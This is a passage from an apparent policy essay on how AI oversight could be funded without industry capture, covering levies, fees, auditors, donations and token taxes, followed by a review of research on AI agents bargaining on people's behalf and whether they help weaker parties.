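In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith or suspend their accounts. A company could later withdraw a voluntary promise, so a law would be safer. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US Senate bill introduced in 2022 and again in 2023, would have protected researchers who collect public data from platforms and given approved researchers access to more data. Neither version passed.

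### Open-weight models and local copies

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run them. Once a watchdog has downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back. The watchdog doesn't have to run the model itself. Many companies host the same open-weight models, so a watchdog can switch to another host if one cuts it off.

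The best open-weight models have usually been months behind the best closed ones. This lag matters little for summarising contracts or sorting public comments, which older models can already do, but it matters more for finding security flaws or following the reasoning of a much newer system. The gap is wider than it appears in public comparisons, because companies use their newest models before releasing them. According to the forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, companies also run these models with far more computing power than the public can buy.

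A model with a trillion weights, each compressed to half a byte, takes up 500 gigabytes, so a campaign group might rent eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to run it. At $2.50 an hour per chip, that costs $20 an hour, which comes to $800 a month for 40 hours of use or about $14,600 a month if the model runs all the time. At the same compression, a model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes. It runs on a good desktop graphics card and is good enough for many document searches.

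Local copies can be useful even if no supplier ever cuts off access. A union that runs a small model on its own computer can search members' medical complaints without sending them to an AI company. It can also repeat an old analysis exactly, because nobody will update the model without the union's knowledge. But a union that stores thousands of members' records has to protect them from hackers, a job it could otherwise leave mostly to a cloud company.

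## Can AI wealth pay for oversight without controlling it?

The groups that check AI companies depend on others for money, as well as for data and models. The second half of the reply to the gradual disempowerment argument is that AI will create enough wealth to pay for oversight.

Oversight costs little compared with what the AI industry spends. The strictest duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on advanced AI introduced in July, would apply to developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years and earned more than $5 billion. There are roughly five leading developers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If all five met that threshold, they would be spending at least $16.7 billion a year on average, and a 1% levy would raise $167 million. That is more than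 the $100 million a year that an earlier draft of the bill proposed for the federal government's AI testing centre.

| Who spends or receives the money | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | 2025 |
| Charitable funders of AI safety work | Roughly $100 million | 2024 |
| Meta, on lobbying the US federal government | $24 million | 2024 |
| Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by AI investors and executives | Over $100 million | Pledged at its launch in 2025 |
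| OpenAI, in revenue | About $13 billion | 2025 |

These figures are a year or two old, and AI companies have grown quickly since. Even then, 1% of OpenAI's revenue would have paid for the British institute. The harder problem is taking the companies' money without giving them influence over how the overseer does its job.

### How an industry gains influence over its regulator

George Stigler, the economist who had called Galbraith's theory a dogma, gave the best-known account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He and Claire Friedland had found no evidence that regulating electricity companies lowered consumer prices, and he wondered why such regulation survived. He concluded that industries usually obtain regulation and that it is "designed and operated primarily" for their benefit.

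Stigler's reasoning resembles Olson's. The economist Sam Peltzman explains in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a ProMarket essay collection, that consumers have too little at stake to follow what a regulator does, while a few firms can organise to reward politicians with campaign money and regulators with jobs.

Peltzman saw this happen with a White House plan he worked on in 1971 to let American truckers and railways compete more freely. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, had it dropped because most members had truckers and a union branch in their districts. Four years later, as president, Ford made the same reform a priority, and it soon became law. By then inflation was high and Congress was spending billions on bankrupt railways, so keeping the old rules had become expensive.

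Stigler's critics accept that firms influence regulators but doubt that this explains most regulation. Peltzman points out that industries usually resist new rules and gain influence over them later. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues against inferring who designed a rule from who gains from it. A regulator has more data on older firms than on newcomers, so it may reasonably trust the older firms more and approve their products faster. An AI regulator might treat established developers the same way even if no one has captured it.

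The economist Andrei Shleifer adds that regulators also make mistakes through ideology, ignorance or narrow goals. He argues that when American officials paused a Covid vaccine over a few blood clots, they were avoiding deaths that people would blame on them. He also thinks regulation often works better than lawsuits, because companies can afford better lawyers than the people they harm.

Carpenter and the historian David Moss describe a form of capture in which a legislature passes a rule to protect the public and a captured agency weakens the rule when applying it. This form fits AI oversight better than Stigler's. Carpenter warns that it is hard to prove, because one first has to establish what the public interest required.

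Influence can reach an AI regulator in several ways:

- **Money.** Companies pay for lobbying and election campaigns, and sometimes for the regulator itself. Leading the Future's early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it favours light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards, so AI money is paying for both sides. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, expect AI spending on the 2028 election to dwarf the amount spent on the 2026 midterms.
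- **Expertise.** Officials may need a company to explain the technology, and the company can then suggest the rules. In October Anthropic was circulating its own draft of a federal AI law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.
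- **Information.** Companies can shape a regulator's view of the risks by choosing what to show it.
- **Jobs.** Staff may go easy on firms they hope to join. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. However, a study of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that those who left to defend companies had been tougher than their colleagues, perhaps because toughness showed their skill.

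### Five ways to pay an overseer

A levy is a charge that every firm in an industry must pay, whereas a user fee pays for a particular service, such as reviewing a new drug. These and other ways of funding oversight differ in who can threaten to withhold the money.

| Source of money | Who sets the amount | Who can stop it | Who chooses the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | The legislature, usually every year | The legislature or government | The government |
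| Levy on the industry | The regulator, or a formula in law | The legislature | The government |
| User fee | The legislature, often after talks with the industry | The legislature, if it doesn't renew the fee | The government |
| Payment to an auditor | The firm and its auditor | The firm, by changing auditor | The firm |
| Donation | The donor | The donor | The donor, by picking whom to support |

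If a regulator is funded from general taxation, firms don't pay it directly, but they can still lobby the politicians who set its budget. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was meant to be protected from this because it draws its money from the central bank without an annual vote. In 2025 its acting director declined to draw the next instalment, and Congress cut the maximum it could draw by nearly half. Exempting a regulator from annual budget votes therefore doesn't protect its funding if lawmakers change the law or the head of the agency declines the money.

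Levies on financial firms pay for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. A bank can't withhold its share to punish the regulator, so the design works well as long as firms can't choose who regulates them. American banks could choose their regulator. Washington Mutual, a large mortgage lender, provided 12% to 15% of the revenue of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, before the bank failed in 2008. Countrywide, another big lender, moved to the same regulator in 2007. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis. Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela studied banks near the points where regulators' fee rates changed, and found that regulators were more lenient with banks that brought in more money.

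A levy on revenue or computing power would also suit AI developers better than one tied to profit, because they can spend billions before they make a profit. The EU's Digital Services Act charges the largest online platforms for their own supervision, but caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide annual profit. A company with $20 billion in profit pays at most $10 million, and one that makes a loss pays nothing, however much supervision it needs. Meta and TikTok challenged the EU's calculations, and in September 2025 a court annulled the fee decisions because the European Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court gave the Commission up to a year to correct this.

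**User fees** have the longest record in drug regulation. Since 1992 companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines, and the fees now cover about two-thirds of the cost of that work. A company pays whether or not the agency approves its drug. But the industry has a say in how the FDA does the work, because the two negotiate targets for review times every five years, before Congress renews the fees.

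Drug reviews did get much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that any additional harm from unsafe drugs caused a loss of at most 56,000. But Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data and the researchers corrected some errors, but a longer study in 2012 found a similar pattern. The evidence suggests that the fees were good for patients overall, but that the deadlines attached to the fees made some decisions worse. An AI regulator that took fees in return for fast reviews could face the same pressure just before a model's launch.

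A firm has the most direct control over oversight when it **hires its own auditors**. The best test comes from Gujarat, an Indian state where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a randomised trial with 473 factories. In the ordinary system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were well above it. For half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the trial changed several things together, it can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factories.

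Donations pay for most independent groups working on AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, holds a stake in the company that was worth about $130 billion in late 2025, and has promised to spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Coefficient Giving, long the largest funder of AI safety, gets most of its money from a co-founder of Facebook who also invested early in Anthropic.

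These donors may want strong oversight, and few others have offered money on that scale. But a gift can affect what its recipient says even if the donor asks for nothing. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues compared American companies' donations with comments on proposed federal rules. After receiving a donation, a non-profit was more likely to comment on the same rule as the donor, and its comment was more like the donor's. An official reading both might think two independent organisations agreed. A watchdog with 20 equal donors can risk offending one of them, but one that gets 60% of its budget from a single founder can't. The founder's wealth also rises and falls with the company the watchdog is supposed to check.

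### How the American bills would pay

In 2026 Congress considered several of these designs for AI. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft bill that would have established the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in law. CAISI, an office in the Commerce Department, was testing AI models with the developers' consent, according to the IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* notes that CAISI had no funding without congressional approval.

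The draft authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, plus fees from licensing private verifiers, ArcaMax reported. It would also have let the office pay technical experts more than usual, which matters because they could work for AI companies instead. But Congress would still have to vote separately to provide the authorised money. The office's powers would have ended after three years.

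The FRONTIER Act, which replaced the draft in July, gave most of this work to a new under secretary of commerce but authorised no money for it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Act also dropped the power to offer higher pay. Developers would pay a registration fee that covers only the cost of registering them. The under secretary would have 180 days to write several sets of rules, and would also have to license verifiers and review incident reports.

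Under the bill's July text, developers would hire and pay the people who check them. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety rules. The very largest would also hire a licensed verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether those rules are good enough. To protect against capture, the bill would bar auditors and their clients from having a financial stake in each other, and an auditor's pay could not depend on its findings. Verifiers would send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, and could lose their licence if they lost their independence. A government auditor would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

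But a developer could still replace a strict verifier with a more lenient one. With only about five possible clients, a verifier might have two, each paying $20 million a year. Losing one would halve its income, so it would have a strong reason to avoid a reputation for strictness. Verifiers would also be immune from most lawsuits over disasters caused by models they had assessed, so the threat of losing the licence would have to be the main deterrent to leniency. Congress could weaken the incentive to be lenient by having the government assign verifiers while developers still pay, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

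The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with so few developers, the government itself might do the assessments faster and more independently. It also warns that a rule requiring an assessment before release is only as strong as the agency's ability to keep up with releases. By December there were three main bills. Hashim and colleagues explain that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act rely on private verifiers, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. None is law. A White House body called the SI Force has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, which lets the firms choose their auditors.

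### A tax on tokens

A tax on AI could raise far more than a levy to fund a regulator. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing AI companies a percentage of what they charge for tokens. The customer's country would collect the tax, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its data centres abroad, and countries with no AI companies would get revenue too.

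A company could evade a token tax by reporting fewer tokens than it sold. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check the count from outside. If that failed, the government would tax the average number of tokens such a model uses, so a company that reported 600 tokens for a task that usually takes 1,000 would pay tax on 1,000. They take this idea from Norway, which taxes oil companies on a standard price instead of the price they report. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's workings. Irwin and colleagues accept that nobody has yet made the first two methods reliable, so a government starting now would need the third, which companies would resist most. Companies that run open-weight models on their own machines could escape the tax.

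The proposal also targets automation less closely than its name suggests. To avoid discouraging investment, it exempts AI that one business sells to another. If the payroll clerk's employer replaced her with AI software, the employer would pay no token tax, but she might pay it when she used a chatbot to draft her grievance. The tax could still raise money but would do little to slow automation, unlike the tax on automated tasks that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend.

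Irwin and colleagues do not set aside any of the revenue for oversight. They expect opposition from abroad and suggest that countries introduce the tax together, since the United States threatened tariffs when European countries taxed American internet companies.

### States that live on AI revenue

A government that taxed AI heavily might become like the oil-rich "rentier states", which live on income from a resource instead of their citizens' work. Such a government has less need to persuade people to pay taxes, and it can use the resource income to buy support or pay for police. Irwin and colleagues raise this danger themselves.

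The claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is overstated. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich countries where people have little say in government. That makes them a better warning about AI, because an AI-funded state could also keep its people comfortable without listening to them.

Cross-country evidence is mixed. Michael Ross (2001) found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a longer period and found that greater dependence on resources did not generally make them less democratic. Studies within one country avoid some of the problems of comparing places as different as Saudi Arabia and Sweden. Luis Martínez found that public services in Colombian municipalities improved much more when extra money came from local property taxes than when it came from oil royalties.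 This supports the idea that people watch public spending more closely when their own taxes fund it.

Norway is the main counterexample. It taxes oil profits at 78% and has remained one of the world's strongest democracies. The oil money goes into a fund that invests abroad, and governments are expected to spend only about 3% of the fund's value a year, which pays for roughly a quarter of the state's budget. Norway also had universal suffrage for more than half a century before it found large oil fields in 1969, so it already had strong institutions to decide how to use the money. Strong institutions may not be enough on their own, since Venezuela was an oil-rich democracy for four decades before its institutions broke down.

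Norway is also an imperfect test of what AI might do. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry, about half of employees belong to unions, and taxes on ordinary work and spending still pay for most of the budget. The government therefore still needs its citizens, despite its oil money. If AI did most of the work, a government could have a similar fund without needing its citizens in the same way.

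Paying people directly would give voters something to defend, but it would not guarantee the payments. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to reduce a budget deficit, and the state's highest court upheld the cut. His successor won in 2018 after promising to restore the full amount, but legislators have not followed the old formula since.

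A government that depends on AI revenue could also be reluctant to act on what its overseers find. Suppose a token tax raises $50 billion a year and one model accounts for a fifth of it. Suspending that model for 90 days, the length of a final emergency order under the July FRONTIER Act, would cost the government about $2.5 billion if customers didn't switch to another model. That is 25 times the yearly budget in the June draft, so the finance ministry might press the regulator to accept a smaller remedy.

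Oversight costs so little that a country could pay for it from ordinary taxes, whatever it did with its AI revenue. The $100 million in the June draft comes to about 30 cents a year for each American. Paying for the regulator this way would protect its budget if AI sales fell, but a finance ministry could still worry about the revenue lost when the regulator suspended a model.

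## If everyone has AI, who gains more?

A government could spend AI revenue on tools for citizens as well as on regulators. But the companies that citizens deal with would buy AI too, and could usually afford more of it. In finance, firms have already adopted AI faster than their supervisors have.

The economist Gordon Tullock published a simple model of contests in 1980 that helps to show what might happen. Two sides compete for something only one can win, such as a court case. If one side puts in resources x and the other puts in y, the first side's chance of winning is:

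x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The number r measures how much extra resources matter. It is low where a case only has to meet a fixed standard, because a tenth lawyer adds little to the work of the first nine. It is high where a small advantage decides the outcome, as when two traders race to buy the same bargain.

Suppose a customer in a dispute with her insurer has 1 unit of resources and the insurer has 10. If a free chatbot gives each of them help worth 5 units, she has 6 and the insurer has 15.

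| How strongly extra resources count (r) | Customer's chance without free help | Customer's chance with 5 free units each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 39% |
| 1 | 9% | 29% |
| 2 | 1% | 14% |

The same help improves the customer's chance in every row, because 5 extra units matter much more to someone who had 1 than to someone who had 10. But AI might instead multiply what each side already has. If it made every unit five times as productive, she would have the equivalent of 5 units and the insurer 50, and at r = 1 her chance would still be 9%. AI could also make extra resources count for more. If r rose from 1 to about 2.5, she would lose her whole gain from the free help.

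The insurer can also respond by spending more. In Tullock's model, each side chooses its spending according to what it stands to win. If a unit costs 1 and the case is worth 12.1 to the customer and 121 to the insurer, they would buy 1 unit and 10 units at r = 1. If both had 5 free units, the customer would buy none and the insurer would buy nearly 15 more. Her chance would be 20%, still twice what it was but well below 29%. She therefore gains most if AI gives everyone the same high minimum, and little or nothing if it mainly rewards whoever spends more.

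### The debate about AI representatives

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* makes the most optimistic case for AI representatives, agents that would advise, negotiate or act for each person. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. Usually it isn't, because people have to find one another, agree terms and enforce them. Krier thinks agents could do in a moment, for pennies, what now costs thousands of dollars in legal fees. If a factory wanted to emit more smoke, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately join together and name a single price.

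How much the residents get depends on who starts with the right. Suppose the extra smoke would earn the factory $5 million and do each resident $300 of harm, or $3 million in total. If the law lets the residents refuse, their agents can sell permission for between $3 million and $5 million. If the law lets the factory emit, the residents would have to offer it at least $5 million to stop, which is more than clean air is worth to them. The factory emits the smoke in both cases, but in the second the residents lose $3 million, and their agents can't prevent it however easily they can bargain. Krier accepts this. He calls the starting rights a constitutional choice and would begin with existing legal rights, leaving changes to democratic politics.

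Greenblatt expects loyal AI representatives to solve most of the problem. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, he suggests requiring AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models, so that those firms compete to offer the representative most loyal to its user. He also suggests that companies release new models often, so that the public's representatives don't fall far behind the AI that the companies use themselves. He admits that good representatives might arrive only after people had lost much of their power.

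Kulveit (2025) replied four days later in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*. He assumes that companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and that theirs would run on far more computing power. A person can sometimes outwit a large company today, because the company's thinking may be no better than that of its cleverest employee. He expects a cheap model to lose to an expensive one much more reliably.

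He also expects companies to coordinate better, because a company's AI systems can share information and pursue one goal, while the representatives of a million people each serve a different person's wishes. The company can also spread its costs. If an insurer spends $1 million on a negotiating agent and uses it with 100,000 customers, it pays $10 per customer, but each customer faces the million-dollar agent.

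Kulveit still wants people to have representatives because he thinks they help at the margin, but he believes people also need a state that aims to empower its citizens. He concedes that nobody has a good theory of how much a gap in ability between two AI systems matters, and says his own research group had to cut back its experiments on this for lack of money.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted that AI representatives would arrive at a time when they could help workers. While AI still needs skilful handling, companies and governments with full-time experts will use it better than a tired worker can. Once it doesn't, it will already have replaced the worker. The commenter also worried about who would control a publicly funded representative. A government could impose the reasonable-sounding requirement that it obey the law before its user, and then change the law. Another reader answered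 that the powerful are not one group, and that rival factions with their own models might stop any one of them from taking over the system.

This commenter asked what a representative could do for a worker with nothing to bargain with. As in the Nash bargaining example, even a perfect negotiator can't win a share of a surplus that doesn't exist. Tullock's model leaves this problem out because it assumes that there is a prize and that somebody, such as a judge, will award it to the winner. A representative could still advise the worker on how to vote or which benefits to claim, but both depend on rights she already has.

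### What happened when agents bargained for people

In December 2025 Anthropic set up a market in which AI agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) explains that Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then haggled without consulting anyone.

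Anthropic secretly ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. In one of the Opus versions, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods as those deals specified.

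People with the stronger agent did better, completing about two more deals each in the mixed versions. Among 161 items that sold in at least two versions, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus sold it.

People with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. They had already seen the results of all four versions. An ordinary customer would see only her own result, so she would have even less reason to suspect that a better agent would have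 done more for her.

The participants were volunteers at an AI company, and Anthropic benefits if people think a stronger model is worth paying for. But agents were assigned at random, so the price gaps probably reflect the difference between the models.

The gaps may be larger in negotiations with companies. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over 50 real products, including cars, homes and electronic devices, with every model playing both buyer and seller against every other. The more capable models generally got better prices in both roles, but the seller's model mattered more. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when the weakest model, GPT-3.5, was the buyer, but changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

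That is bad for consumers, because the company is usually the seller. It could gain a lot by upgrading its agent, while a customer might gain little by upgrading hers. Some buyers' agents also exceeded their user's budget or paid more than the retail price, and they won smaller discounts when they had more money to spend.

Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time. The middle group did so 0.6% of the time, and the strongest group never did.

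However, a stronger model didn't always get a larger share of the gains. When the three companies' best models negotiated with one another, Alibaba's highly capable model kept only 27% as a seller. A GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2% of the gains from a GPT-5.2 seller, not much less than the 37.9% a GPT-5.2 buyer got. Switching the seller between these two models moved the split by roughly 17 points, so the seller's model again seems to have mattered more than the buyer's.

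Among the factors that Liang and Xu varied, each agent's instructions about patience accounted for 90% of the variation in how the two sides split the gains. A worker who needs money this week could therefore tell her agent to bargain as if she could wait a year. But in the experiment each agent knew the other's setting, whereas an employer that knew the worker was short of money might not believe that her agent would wait.

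Differences in how people instruct their agents may also create inequality. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), people wrote their own instructions for agents that bought and sold for them, and the results were at least as unequal as when people negotiated with one another. *Agentic Interactions* calls the skill of getting an agent to do what one wants "machine fluency" and finds that it varies widely. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to be tough made no measurable difference after Anthropic adjusted for the higher prices that tough sellers had asked for. Claude wrote those agents' instructions from its interviews, which may have reduced the advantage of people who are good at writing them. An interview might therefore be a fairer way to set up an agent for someone who has never used one.

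AI representatives may also get worse treatment than the people they represent. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports an experiment in which players labelled as AI ended up with less, even when the label described them as delegates for humans. The experiment tested the label rather than real AI agents, which may bargain differently. If the effect holds outside the laboratory, it would hurt a customer whose agent negotiates with a human manager.

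### Agents that waste a strong position

An AI representative is more useful if it can detect when its user has leverage. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the sale of a house. The seller would accept $225,000 or more and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People given the same task typically settled at $230,000. The researchers gave one side either a good alternative and plenty of time, or a poor alternative and a deadline, to see whether the models changed their behaviour.

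The models mostly ignored these differences, and they often conceded more when their position was strong than when it was weak. When GPT-4.1-nano negotiated for both sides with full details of the house, the typical price was $235,000 whether the seller's position was strong or weak. All four models in the study came from OpenAI's smaller, cheaper range, so the results may not apply to the best models.

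Larger models have trouble with a related skill, using what they know about the other side to get a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. Some agents received a ranked list of what the other side wanted. They understood it and referred to it in their reasoning, but didn't reliably get better deals. Sellers with the list did worse than those without it, because they tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for much in return. The final price depended more on the first price anyone mentioned than on what either side valued.

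Agents can also agree too easily. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of agents reached a deal 96.2% of the time, but the average deal wasted about a fifth of the value the two sides could have shared. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, yet 76.6% of the deals missed it. Krier may be right that agents will make bargaining easier, but that doesn't always lead to good deals.

For now, these weaknesses may protect customers a little. An insurer's agent might have evidence that a customer urgently needs money and fail to use it. But a company that has the same negotiation thousands of times can measure the results and give its agent a firm price limit, which the agent can follow without reasoning about leverage. A customer who negotiates once can't learn this way. Later models may also make fewer of these mistakes, which would help whoever already has the stronger position.

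### Evidence that the weaker side gains

Outside negotiations, several studies have found that AI helps weaker performers most. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their employer introduced an AI assistant, and found that they resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and did better work, while the most skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks and found that ChatGPT narrowed the gap between the best and worst performers. These findings support the idea that AI gives everyone a common minimum level of performance.

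Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, doubt that this will carry over to AI agents. The people in these studies used AI as a tool and did the rest of the work themselves, so their own time limited how much help they could use. An agent can do a whole task alone, and a company can run thousands of them. Sharp and colleagues therefore expect inequality to depend on whether people can get an agent, how good it is and how many they can run.

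But Sharp and colleagues cite research showing that identical agents increasingly repeat one another's work, so each extra copy adds less. In Tullock's terms, this keeps r low. A mix of different agents working together can keep improving, but it costs more to build.

AI doesn't always help weaker performers. In a field experiment in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners an AI mentor. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, but those who were struggling did about 8% worse. Unlike customer-support workers, who answer similar questions all day, a business owner has to judge which advice to follow. A person deciding whether to accept an employer's settlement offer is probably more like the business owner.

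AI may narrow a gap in quality without narrowing the gap in results, because the other side can adjust. On Freelancer.com, weaker writers improved their cover letters the most with AI, but employers then gave the letters less weight.

The strongest case that AI helps the weaker side may be in dealings with online platforms. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that agents could reduce platforms' power over their users. An agent can compare prices across shops, challenge an unfair charge and move a customer's business elsewhere. It can also find other people with the same complaint and help them leave together. All this helps the customer argue her case and also gives her better options if the platform refuses.

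Platforms have a reason to stop this. Their terms of use often ban automated access, and some platforms have sued the companies that make agents. They also have fair complaints, since an agent answering one question may load far more pages than a person would. Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead. The agent would have to identify itself, and a platform could restrict it only to prevent a specific harm.

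An American appeals court moved some way in that direction in August 2026, when it lifted a preliminary ban that Amazon had won on a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity. The court found that Amazon was unlikely to show that the agent had broken computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. It also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). In September the court left that ruling in place, so Perplexity's agent can keep shopping on Amazon for its users (MediaPost).

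In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to make searching and negotiating much easier, but also to flood markets with requests and encourage sellers to disguise their prices. They consider the net effect on people's welfare an open question.

### A basic service and fairer matches

Krier proposes a publicly funded minimum to address unequal access to agents. Governments or charities could provide basic representatives, as some courts provide defence lawyers, or give people vouchers to spend on the agent of their choice. He would fund them most generously for voting, healthcare and legal rights, and not for parking disputes. He expects the cost to fall towards zero, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The comparison is a little misleading, because a company can do far more with a thousand agents than a billionaire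 can with a thousand phones.

Sharp and colleagues discuss a similar idea called "universal basic agency". Everyone would have a right to a useful agent, even if some people had better ones. They leave open whether a government should run the service or subsidise private ones. They warn that a government that relied on a single provider might find it hard to switch and would weaken competition.

In the contest model, a basic service corresponds to the 5 free units. It improves the weaker side's chance at every r in the table, but that chance is highest where r is low. A tenant claiming a benefit with fixed rules would therefore get closer to equal footing than a worker negotiating pay. The service could also correct some of the failures in the experiments. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check on contracts that weaker models negotiate, so that no agent accepts a deal that loses money.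 Since people in Project Deal couldn't tell that they had done badly, a service with many users could show each user what others had paid for the same thing.

Matching agents of similar ability would address the gap directly. Pattison and colleagues mention a proposal for credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar capability. An online marketplace could require this of all its traders. But an insurer or employer has no reason to volunteer, and the payroll clerk can't refuse to deal with her employer's agent. A fair match would also be hard to define. Liang and Xu found that a highly capable model can be a poor seller, so two agents with similar scores on general tests might still bargain very unequally.

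Governments could instead cap the power of the agents companies use, but Sharp and colleagues warn that caps could hold back useful innovation. Limits on the terms of a deal may be easier to enforce than limits on the software. A minimum wage, for example, protects workers from a better negotiator because neither side's agent can legally agree to less, and an inspector can check a payslip without knowing which model negotiated it.
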